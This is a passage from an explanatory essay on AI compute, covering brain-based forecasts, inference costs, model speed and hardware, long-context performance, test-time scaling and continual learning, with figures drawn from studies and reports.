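A synapse differs from a weight, though. Synapses change over seconds and over years, and each may hold more information than a single number. They are also noisy, so a brain may need many of them to store reliably what a computer could store in one weight. If we instead measure memory by what people can recall, Kimi's weights take up about 4,000 times as much space as the billion bits in Bostrom's figure for an adult's long-term memory.

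### Forecasts anchored on the brain

Moravec used his estimate to predict that cheap machines powerful enough to match a brain would appear in the 2020s. The hardware arrived roughly on time, since by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14 FLOP/s. But hardware that can run a human-level program is not much use until someone has trained the program, and training takes far more computation than running. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP per picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

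Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the funder Open Philanthropy, therefore tried to forecast when someone could afford to train a model that would transform the economy. Her 2020 report is known as Bio Anchors because it compares the computing needed for training with several amounts of computing in biology. The smallest is the computing one brain does while growing up, which is 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest, about 10^41 FLOP, is an estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Most of the anchors in between are based on a network about as powerful as a brain and estimates of how much data it would need. Cotra then projected chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms, and got a median date of around 2050. Two years later she moved it to around 2040.

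In 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed how Cotra's forecast had held up. The reviewer said in the discussion afterwards that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress had been far too low, which made the forecast much too late, and that the rest of the model was more or less correct. When she wrote the report, only one study had tried to measure algorithmic progress, and she rounded its already low figure down.

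One commenter suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted one number if another had been higher. The author replied that she had little freedom over the number that mattered most because there was only one study to use. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so the model could easily be adjusted.

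The comparison with Kimi suggests that the brain anchor may have been too high as well, at least for work with language. That would also have made the forecast too late, because a model that needs less computing to run usually needs less to train. We can't fully judge the forecast yet, since people still disagree about what would count as transformative AI. But Cotra underestimated, among other things, how quickly software would reduce the computing that a mind needs, which is a reason not to treat that amount as a fixed property of minds.

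### The falling price of a given ability

In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT tried to separate the effect of software from everything else that makes AI cheaper. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on standard tests by the lowest market price per token, for dates from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value at the time, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5.3-fold per year on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice science exam, and 11.7-fold per year on competition mathematics.

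Some of this fall came from companies accepting lower profits. Anyone with enough chips can run a model whose weights are public, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for these models fell about 4.6-fold per year on both tests. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4 per year, which leaves a factor of a little over 3 for better algorithms. The researchers count better training data as an algorithmic improvement, along with designs like Kimi's that use only a few of the weights for each token.

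A threefold gain every year would reduce the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 243 in five years. But the estimate is shaky. For the science exam, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and when Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, not just the best-value ones, the gain on that exam disappeared.

A larger study from Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), found an even faster fall in price. It tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond. In early 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's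 o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents per question.

The price in that example fell faster than average. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by 66 percent per quarter, and two years later they are falling by 32 percent. This may be because a company can charge extra for an ability until its competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profits rather than less computing.

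Scores can also improve without the model becoming more useful. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that developers may train models specifically to do well on popular tests, though this alone can't explain the trend. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that real work also involves failed attempts, checking, and a person who approves the result. The reader expected the total cost to fall much more slowly.

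### The rising price of the best models

The newest AI abilities are becoming more expensive to run, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a high-effort version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test fixed, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, so much of the apparent progress came from spending more. Higher spending made much less difference on the programming and mathematics tests.

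The two trends are compatible. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score becomes ten times as expensive.

The first AI system able to do everything a person can do at a desk may therefore be very expensive to run, even if such systems eventually need far less computing than a brain. Suppose it costs $1,000 an hour. If the price of real work fell as fast as the price of reaching a given test score has, the same ability would cost about $77 an hour a year later and $6 an hour the year after that.

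## How fast a single AI system can think

More computing power doesn't always make one AI system think faster. A company that buys twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, but each copy may write no faster than before, because it has to finish each token before starting the next.

### Ticks and tokens

A chip's clock rate is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks, since even a small matrix multiplication takes thousands of clock ticks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the time per token on an A100 chip. Fetching a number from the closest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next closest 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds. A typical language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications. Each multiplication needs the result of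 the one before, so about 200 must run in sequence, which takes about 20 milliseconds per token. At 1.4 billion ticks a second, the chip therefore produces about 50 tokens a second, or one every 28 million ticks.

Brains, too, are slower as a whole than their parts. A neuron can fire 200 times a second, but people don't have ideas that quickly.

One reader of the post suggested giving each weight its own multiplier, so that a whole layer would take only a few ticks. A model with 175 billion weights would then need as many multipliers as about 310,000 H100 chips (the A100's successor) contain. The reader thought such a machine could run about a million times as fast as a brain. The post's author replied that signals would take a long time to cross that much silicon. The reader conceded that owners would earn more from slower machines that share their hardware among users.

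### How long one token takes

Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips allow a rough calculation of how fast the model can write for one user:

1. Reading all 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's rated memory speed, but 2.9 milliseconds at the 30 percent of that speed that real racks reach.
2. Other delays add 5 milliseconds. The chips have to exchange results, start each new calculation and wait for whichever of them has the most work. The total is 7.9 milliseconds, or 127 tokens per second.
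3. A technique called speculative decoding roughly triples the speed, to about 380 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time it reads its weights from memory. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, say four. The large model then processes all four guesses in a single pass, which takes little longer than processing one because the chips mostly wait for memory. If the large model would have chosen the same first three tokens but a different fourth, the software keeps the three and replaces the fourth with the large model's choice. The user gets four tokens from one pass of the large model, the same four it would have written by itself. The guesses are often right because a lot of text, such as the end of a common phrase or the closing brackets in a program, is predictable.

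The calculation underestimates the speed of a rack with a single user. Kimi's designers divided most of its weights into groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. So the rack only has to read about 15 gigabytes, instead of 500, for the user's next token, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond even at 30 percent of the rated speed. But the other 5 milliseconds of each step don't get shorter, so the speed before speculative decoding rises only from 127 tokens per second to about 196. As more users join, their tokens use different experts, and with about 100 users the rack has to read nearly all the weights for every step.

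### Why more chips eventually slow a model down

If reading the weights takes too long, an obvious solution is to divide them among more chips, which can all read at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how far this can go. The chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and combining takes longer when there are more of them. A simplified version of his formula for the time per token is

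T = 2·L·r·t·(√N − 1) + W / (N·B)

Here L is the number of layers, r is the number of times per layer that the chips combine results, and t is the time a message takes to get from one chip to the next. N is the number of chips, W is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the memory speed of one chip. Adding chips makes the second term smaller but the first term larger.

Take Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, running on H100 chips that read 3.35 terabytes per second. The chips combine results four times per layer, and a message takes about a microsecond. The formula gives 90 tokens per second with 4 chips and 236 with 26 chips, which is the maximum. With 100 chips, the speed falls back to 162. (The fastest company offering this model on such chips in 2024 managed about 150.)

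This is a problem for Steinhardt's rule that a company can replace k³ copies of a model with one that is k² times as fast. Erdil argues that if the rule were right, companies would already offer much faster models. He says the rule ignores the delay in combining results, which is small for a few chips and overwhelming for many. So having enough chips doesn't guarantee Steinhardt's figure of 125 times human speed.

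Changes to the model or the hardware can raise this maximum. Some models run two parts of each layer at the same time, which can halve the number of times the chips have to combine results. With that change, the formula's maximum for a model like Llama 3 70B would rise from 236 tokens per second to about 364. Faster connections between chips would raise it further.

### Fast service or many users

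Most companies run their models well below the maximum speed. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens per second, Claude Opus 4.7 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 to 60. Some companies also sold faster versions. *The Sol Also Rises*, a commentary from that summer, puts the fast setting of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, at about 100 tokens per second and the fast version of Claude Opus 4.8 at about 150.

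The slower speeds come from serving many people on the same chips, which is cheaper because one reading of the weights serves all of them. But the chips must also read each user's own KV cache. With Kimi, a user with 8,000 tokens of context adds about 0.3 gigabytes of reading to every step, and a user with 128,000 tokens adds about 4. On Epoch AI's figures, 120 users with 128,000 tokens each would increase the amount the rack reads per step from 500 gigabytes to about 1,000, and the time per step from 8 milliseconds to nearly 11.

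The rate at which processors can do arithmetic also limits speed. Once there are enough users to keep the processors fully occupied, adding more slows everyone down without increasing total output. Longer contexts reduce the number of users needed to reach this point. In Epoch AI's example, it is about 870 users with contexts of 8,000 tokens but only 130 with contexts of 25,000.

Erdil's formula also implies that, with enough users, the fastest arrangement of a given kind of chip costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Spending more than that on the same kind of chip doesn't increase speed any further.

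### Putting the memory on the chip

Several companies have got around the memory problem by building chips that store the weights right beside the circuits that use them. These chips use SRAM, a type of memory that is much faster than high-bandwidth memory but takes up far more silicon per bit.

Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into dozens of chips. According to Cerebras (2026), each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory and can read 21,000 terabytes per second. That is about 36 times the memory speed of Epoch AI's rack and about a three-hundredth of its capacity. A large model therefore has to span several wafers. Each wafer holds some of the layers, and every token passes through the wafers in order.

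OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most intelligent model, could write up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras's wafers, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras says the weights, numerical precision and context settings were the same as in the standard version, so the extra speed came from hardware rather than a smaller model. Only a small group of customers had access at first.

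Groq 3 LPX, a system sold by the chipmaker Nvidia, takes the opposite approach and spreads 128 gigabytes of SRAM over 256 small chips. Dividing each calculation so finely would normally run into the problem Erdil describes. Before a chip sends data, it usually has to request the transfer, wait for confirmation from the other chip and compete with other traffic for the link. For small pieces of data, these steps can take longer than the transfer itself. Nvidia's software avoids these delays by scheduling every transfer to the exact clock tick before the model starts running. A chip can then send each piece of a result as soon as it is ready, and the receiving chip uses it when it arrives.

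The testing company Artificial Analysis measured this system running Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model from Google, at 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context and 3,382 with 10,000. NVIDIA's own test on a set of programming questions gave a median of 4,767 tokens per second.

Amazon combines both types of memory. Its ordinary Trainium3 chip reads the user's text, then a new chip, the Trainium3SR, writes the answer (Dotson 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Amazon's language model Ergo writes 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on both chips. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* puts Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights, slightly more than Kimi K2.6, with 55 billion used for each token.

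According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, a Trainium3SR system has 512 gigabytes of on-chip memory and reads 41,000 terabytes per second. At half a byte per weight, reading all of Ergo's weights at that speed would take about 13 microseconds. At 2,200 tokens per second, each token takes about 455 microseconds. Reading from memory, which was the biggest problem on ordinary chips, therefore takes at most 3 percent of the time, and most of the rest must go on arithmetic, communication and other delays.

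### Writing several tokens at once

Diffusion models refine many tokens at once, which reduces the number of passes rather than making each pass faster. In June 2026, Willison (2026) tried Google's DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion weights and uses about 4 billion at a time. It returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or at least 500 per second, including the time to send the request over the internet.

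That is slower than Gemma 4 31B on Groq's chips, but it didn't require special hardware. The disadvantage, as Liu and colleagues found, is that refining an answer doesn't replace long step-by-step reasoning.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists many other ways to save time. Models could reason in fewer words, or learn to skip much of their written reasoning. Programmers could invent languages that need fewer tokens. Manufacturers could build chips with one model's weights permanently wired in, and run those chips faster with better cooling. The essay starts from a demonstration in which a model finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds. By the essay's guess, all these methods together might reduce that to 10 milliseconds.

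Nobody has combined these methods, and some, such as removing layers, are likely to make a model less capable. The essay gives good reason to think that the speeds of 2026 are far below any physical limit. But a company has to want the extra speed enough to pay for it, and a chip with one model wired into it becomes obsolete when a better model appears.

### Comparing tokens with human speed

People speak at about 150 words per minute, or about 3.3 tokens per second. The table compares this with the speeds of AI systems.

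| System | Context | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary services, May 2026 | Varies | 30 to 60 | 9 to 18 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | Not given | Up to 750 | 230 | OpenAI |
| Ergo on Trainium3 and Trainium3SR | Not given | Up to 2,200 | 670 | Dotson |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 100,000 tokens | 3,431 | 1,000 | NVIDIA |

By this measure, AI systems have already passed most of the forecasts of 5 to 100 times human speed. Using Steinhardt's figure of 380 words per minute for human thought would divide these multiples by about 2.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol would still be nearly 90 times as fast as a person.

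These multiples exaggerate how much faster the models think, because a single thought can take many tokens. Suppose a person solves a puzzle in ten minutes and a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve it. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes nearly seven minutes, so it is only one and a half times as fast as the person, although it writes 15 times as fast as people speak. At 750 tokens per second, it takes 27 seconds and is 22 times as fast as the person.

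People also do much of their thinking without words. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess. A carpenter can see that a shelf won't fit without putting it into words, while a language model might need hundreds of tokens to work out the same thing.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), by the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, presses about ten keys a second, and each letter of English text carries only about one bit of information, because the letters before it make it fairly easy to guess. Memory contests, video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded give broadly similar figures. Our senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second.

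If a token is about four letters and each letter carries about one bit, a model that writes 750 tokens per second produces about 3,000 bits per second, or 300 times Zheng and Meister's figure of 10. But this comparison has the same weakness as the one with speech, because it counts only output. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 possible moves has produced only about 5 bits, despite having done a lot of thinking.

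Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, and that Zheng and Meister had left out most of the fast, unconscious processing that people need to control their bodies. Someone walking over rough ground while talking constantly adjusts dozens of muscles, and a count of their words doesn't include any of that. This is a good objection to treating 10 bits per second as the speed of the whole brain, but it matters less for deliberate reasoning, which does seem to be slow.

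The post on clock speeds compares brains and models by how much arithmetic they do. It assumes a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, and concludes that those models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But this comparison measures how much work each does rather than how long each takes, which matters because no person can use their brain's capacity to write 1,000 tokens a second.

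Speed means little without quality. Computers multiply numbers more than ten billion times as fast as people do, but nobody concludes that they think ten billion times as fast.

The models' advantage over people is much larger in reading than in writing, because they can process all the tokens of a text in parallel. On Epoch AI's idealised figures, a rack takes about a millisecond to process 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words. A person reading 240 words per minute would need 25 minutes, about 1.5 million times as long. Even if queues and other delays kept the model from starting its answer for a second, it would have read the text 1,500 times as fast as a person.

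### Time taken on the same task

The best way to compare speeds is to give people and AI systems the same work and time them. METR does this with software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It hires skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than the experts on tasks the agents complete. It doesn't give exact times for the agents, because those depend heavily on who runs the model and how.

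Agents finish sooner partly because they write faster, but also because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would write a bit, test it and write some more, and they have less to look up. The comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage somewhat, because METR's experts are new to each task, and someone who already knew the software would finish sooner.

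METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take human experts, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of the model's speed. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself usually takes much less time (METR, 2026).

OpenAI found a larger difference in 2025 with GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work, such as legal briefs and engineering designs, that took experts about seven hours each on average. Models finished them roughly 100 times faster, counting only the time the models spent running. Most of that gain disappeared once the researchers added the time for an expert to check each result and redo the work that wasn't good enough.

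An AI system can also perform as well as people but more slowly. In 1997, according to the post on clock speeds, chess programs on home computers could play as well as the best people only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. The same could happen with new abilities that require a model to try a very large number of approaches.

Faster chips speed up a model's writing more than they speed up whole tasks. In a comparison by Cerebras, GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode completed GDPval tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions where nearly all the time goes on reasoning, it was 6.9 times as fast. If the model really was writing 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12 percent of the original time on the GDPval tasks went on other things, such as running programs and opening files. Even a model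 that wrote infinitely fast would then finish those tasks only about nine times as fast.

Amazon (2026) reports a similar gap between writing speed and working speed. Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes to complete a software task, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival Chinese model, took 21.7 minutes. Ergo was therefore about 1.5 times as fast at completing tasks, although Dotson says it generally writes more than twice as fast as models of similar ability on the same Trainium3 chips.

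Even so, a smaller gain on whole tasks can make an agent much faster than a human. Suppose an agent already takes a quarter of the time an expert needs, which would fit METR's "several times faster". If faster chips cut its time on tasks by a factor of 5.6, it would do an expert's eight-hour day of work in about 21 minutes.

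## Whether memory and thinking time can be expanded on demand

Faster chips produce an answer sooner but don't improve it. People who expect machines to outthink us often assume that a machine could also get more memory and computing whenever a problem needed it. That could mean giving a model a longer context, letting it search external storage, having it do more computing on a question, or replacing it with a larger or retrained model. A user can get the first three within seconds, but training a new model takes weeks or months, so switching to a larger one is quick only if it already exists.

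### What a long context costs

A long context is expensive mainly because of the KV cache. For every token, each layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To write the next token, the layer compares it with all the stored keys to work out which earlier tokens matter, then blends their values. For Llama 3 70B, the Meta model with 80 layers, the size of the cache works out like this:

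1. In each layer, a token's key and value have 1,024 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, they take up 4,096 bytes.
2. Over 80 layers, that comes to about 328,000 bytes per token.
3. A session of 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words, therefore needs 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an H100 chip.
4. A million tokens, if the model could accept them, would need 328 gigabytes, over twice as much as its weights.

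Newer designs compress the cache. Kimi K2.6 needs only about 4 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, so a million would take a little over 30.

The size of the cache grows in proportion to the length of the session, while the number of comparisons grows roughly with its square.

Agents make this worse because they call the model again after every action. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and each adds 10,000 tokens to its context. The context ends up at a million tokens, but the model has processed 10,000, then 20,000, then 30,000 and so on, for a total of 50.5 million. About 98 percent of those are tokens it had already processed. Claude Fable 5.2 has a context of a million tokens and costs $8 per million input tokens, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. Reading the full context once would cost $8, and the whole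 session would cost $404 if the chips reprocessed everything after each action. In practice, they keep the KV cache between actions, and companies charge much less for the tokens in it.

Most of the input to real agents is text they are rereading. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that by August 2026, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from cached text. At one consultancy, old conversation made up 96 percent of the agents' input. Token counts therefore greatly overstate how much new material agents take in, though the cached text still occupies memory, which is already in short supply.

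### How well models use a long context

A model may accept a million tokens without making good use of them. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Each model's average score over the full range was lower than its average up to 128,000 tokens, by a mean of 24.3 percent across models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 percent, while a version of GLM-4.7 that doesn't reason before answering lost 60.5 percent. When a text was too long for a model, the researchers cut out the middle, so some of the drop comes from text the model never saw.

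The losses also depend on the task. GPT-5.2 was still almost perfect at learning from examples in its context, but its score for finding particular items in a long text fell from 88 to 47. Agentpedia gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test that involves following links in a long list. The model scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million when it had to follow links over several steps, but 97.5 at a million when it only had to find everything that linked directly to one item.

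*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, at lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the models' accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and most became more likely to make up answers about things that weren't in the documents.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, separating finding a fact from keeping track of something that changes. The best models were nearly perfect at finding facts. But when they had to follow balls under cups through a long series of swaps, or keep count of coins in many piles, they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy. The models also had to make predictions, such as a chess player's next move from a record of past games. More games should have made this easier, and sometimes did at moderate lengths,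 but scores fell at longer lengths.

The cup results are less damning than they look, because the researchers told the models not to use code. A short program could follow half a million tokens of swaps without a mistake. The researchers also limited reasoning to about 16,000 tokens, too few to write down every swap in the longest lists. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems suggest that a model needs reasoning that grows in proportion to the list, so a model with a fixed limit should eventually fail as lists get longer. Still, a model can't write a program for everything it has to keep track of, such as how the other side's position in a negotiation has shifted over a month of emails.

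*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern at about 128,000 tokens. Several leading models did well on the basic tasks, but all of them did far worse as the tasks got harder.

Better designs can make the context much longer. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that attends only to the parts of its memory that seem relevant. Its score on a question-answering test fell by 8.8 percent as the context grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, while the score of the ordinary model it was based on had collapsed by the time the context reached 512,000 tokens. But each question in that test depends on only a few passages, which the design is best at finding, so the result doesn't show that the model could reason about all 100 million tokens together.

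### Storage outside the network

A model doesn't need everything in its context if it can look things up. Schuurmans proved that a large enough external memory makes a language model computationally universal, but that doesn't guarantee the model will retrieve the right information.

The usual way to expand a model's memory is retrieval. Software cuts a collection of documents into passages and indexes them, either by their words or by lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For each question, it finds the passages that match best and pastes them into the model's context. This takes little computation, and the collection can be enormous. But retrieval can miss an important passage that doesn't resemble the question. It also doesn't help much if someone wants to know how many of 10,000 customer letters are complaints, since the model has to read every letter.

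Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide how to read:

1. Software stores the whole text in a programming environment. At first, the model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and its opening words.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call another copy of the model on each piece, thousands of times if necessary. Each copy starts with a fresh context and returns only its answer.
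4. The answers stay in the programming environment until the model has combined them.

(*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares the arrangement to a stack in which the model reads only the top sheet.)

Zhang and colleagues tested this against other methods with GPT-5, which could take in 272,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Method | Searching 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens) | Labelling and counting nearly every entry (131,000) | Comparing nearly every pair of entries (32,000) |
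|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context | 0 (too long) | 44 | 0.1 |
| Keyword retrieval | 51 | 38 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summaries | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of copies | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

For searching, recursion was no better than putting the text in a file and letting an ordinary coding agent look through it. Recursion did better at comparing pairs, where the amount of work grows with the square of the text's length. GPT-5 scored almost nothing on this task when it read the text directly, even though the text easily fitted into its context. The obstacle was therefore organising a very large number of small comparisons, rather than the size of the context.

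Recursion wasn't especially expensive. With one level of copies, answering a search question cost $0.99 on average, whereas having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. But recursion depends on the model writing good code. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, often made coding errors, and its score on the counting task fell from 48 with one level of copies to 32 with three.

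Agents can also keep notes. When Anthropic had its models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, saving notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. A better model seems to benefit more from notes, perhaps because it is better at choosing what to write down.

Notes still lose a lot of useful information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running the same model on the same unfamiliar games. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. It scored lower with notes alone even though its notes were very good, written in a compact shorthand it had invented for recording positions, rules and plans.

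### Thinking longer about one question

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to use more computing on a question. A model can write one longer chain of reasoning. It can make many complete attempts, from which software selects one by a vote or a check. Or it can search by starting several lines of reasoning, dropping the weak ones early and continuing the rest. A single chain is the simplest method, but if it starts with a misconception, the model has to detect and correct it by itself.

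Many attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt independently has a probability p of being right, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 percent chance in 500. But someone or something has to recognise the right answer. Voting won't find it if 20 percent of attempts give the same wrong answer, because more attempts make that answer more likely to win.

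Even a good checker can fail when right answers are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000, and the model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts. In a million attempts, the checker would accept about 100 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. Ten million attempts wouldn't improve that ratio. If the checker scores answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, extra attempts can make the final choice worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that happens to get a very high score.

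AI has done so well in mathematics in large part because Lean, a proof-checking program, almost never accepts a faulty proof, so a company can keep paying for attempts until one passes. There is no equivalent for business plans or theories of history, so the benefit of extra attempts there depends on how good the judge is.

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. The table shows how this setting affected results on two tests of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. The figures come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* and its report on GPT-6 Astra. Costs are per task for Opus 4.8 and for the whole test for Astra.

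| Effort | Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2 | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, own notes only | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 62.2%, $1.68 | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 71.7%, $2.39 | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 72.1%, $2.74 | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | Not given | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
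| Maximum | Not completed | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Opus 4.8's score levels off early as effort increases. Going from low to medium effort cost 71 cents more per task and raised the score by 9.5 points. Going from medium to high cost another 35 cents but added only 0.4 points, with more than a quarter of the tasks still unsolved. This pattern is typical, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

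Astra's results with its own notes are different. From low effort upwards, the score kept rising, and maximum effort was the cheapest setting of all. Thinking harder about each move probably let the model finish games in fewer moves, which saved more than the thinking cost. But memory made a much bigger difference than effort. With its earlier work kept, Astra scored 96.7 percent even on the lowest setting. (After that there was hardly any room to improve, so the last column can't show where the benefits of thinking run out.)

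Long problems are hard partly because errors build up. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied a family of DeepSeek models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of different sizes. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems got bigger, which is what one would expect if every step carried a small risk of error. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a model has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000. Larger models could handle bigger problems, with diminishing returns, but they didn't need fewer tokens. A reliable check after each step would improve these odds, because the model could redo a failed step instead of carrying the mistake forward.

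Current plateaus may not last. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two ways that extra thinking can help. Some models improve only until they are using as much computing per task as they did in training. Some newer ones keep improving far beyond that, and Tillman expects companies to extend this by managing contexts and teams of agents better. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, is more doubtful about teams, and thinks that adding agents helps to get through many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether, though experimental evidence is limited.

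### Learning that lasts

Whatever a model works out while thinking is usually lost when the session ends. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists this among the main limits of spending more computing on each question. Saving the result in a file doesn't change the model's weights, so it helps with the next problem only if the model finds the file and uses it. For example, a model with a Portuguese grammar in storage can look up a verb ending, but it will have to look it up again each time it needs it.

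Companies update the weights by releasing new models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2026 for that model and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. Continual learning would update a model's weights as it works. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which changing the weights to add one fact damages others stored in the same weights. Developers can reduce this by mixing old examples in with the new ones, limiting changes to important weights, or adding new parts to the network for new material. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls the results promising but says that integrating new knowledge smoothly is still a fundamental challenge.

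Teaching a model even simple facts by changing its weights is difficult. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another. That is a small number, since a person starting a new job learns more in a morning. Varied examples of a fact helped a model answer new kinds of question about it more than repeating the same examples did. Learning later facts could make a model stop using earlier ones, though the probabilities it gave to possible answers sometimes still showed a trace of them.

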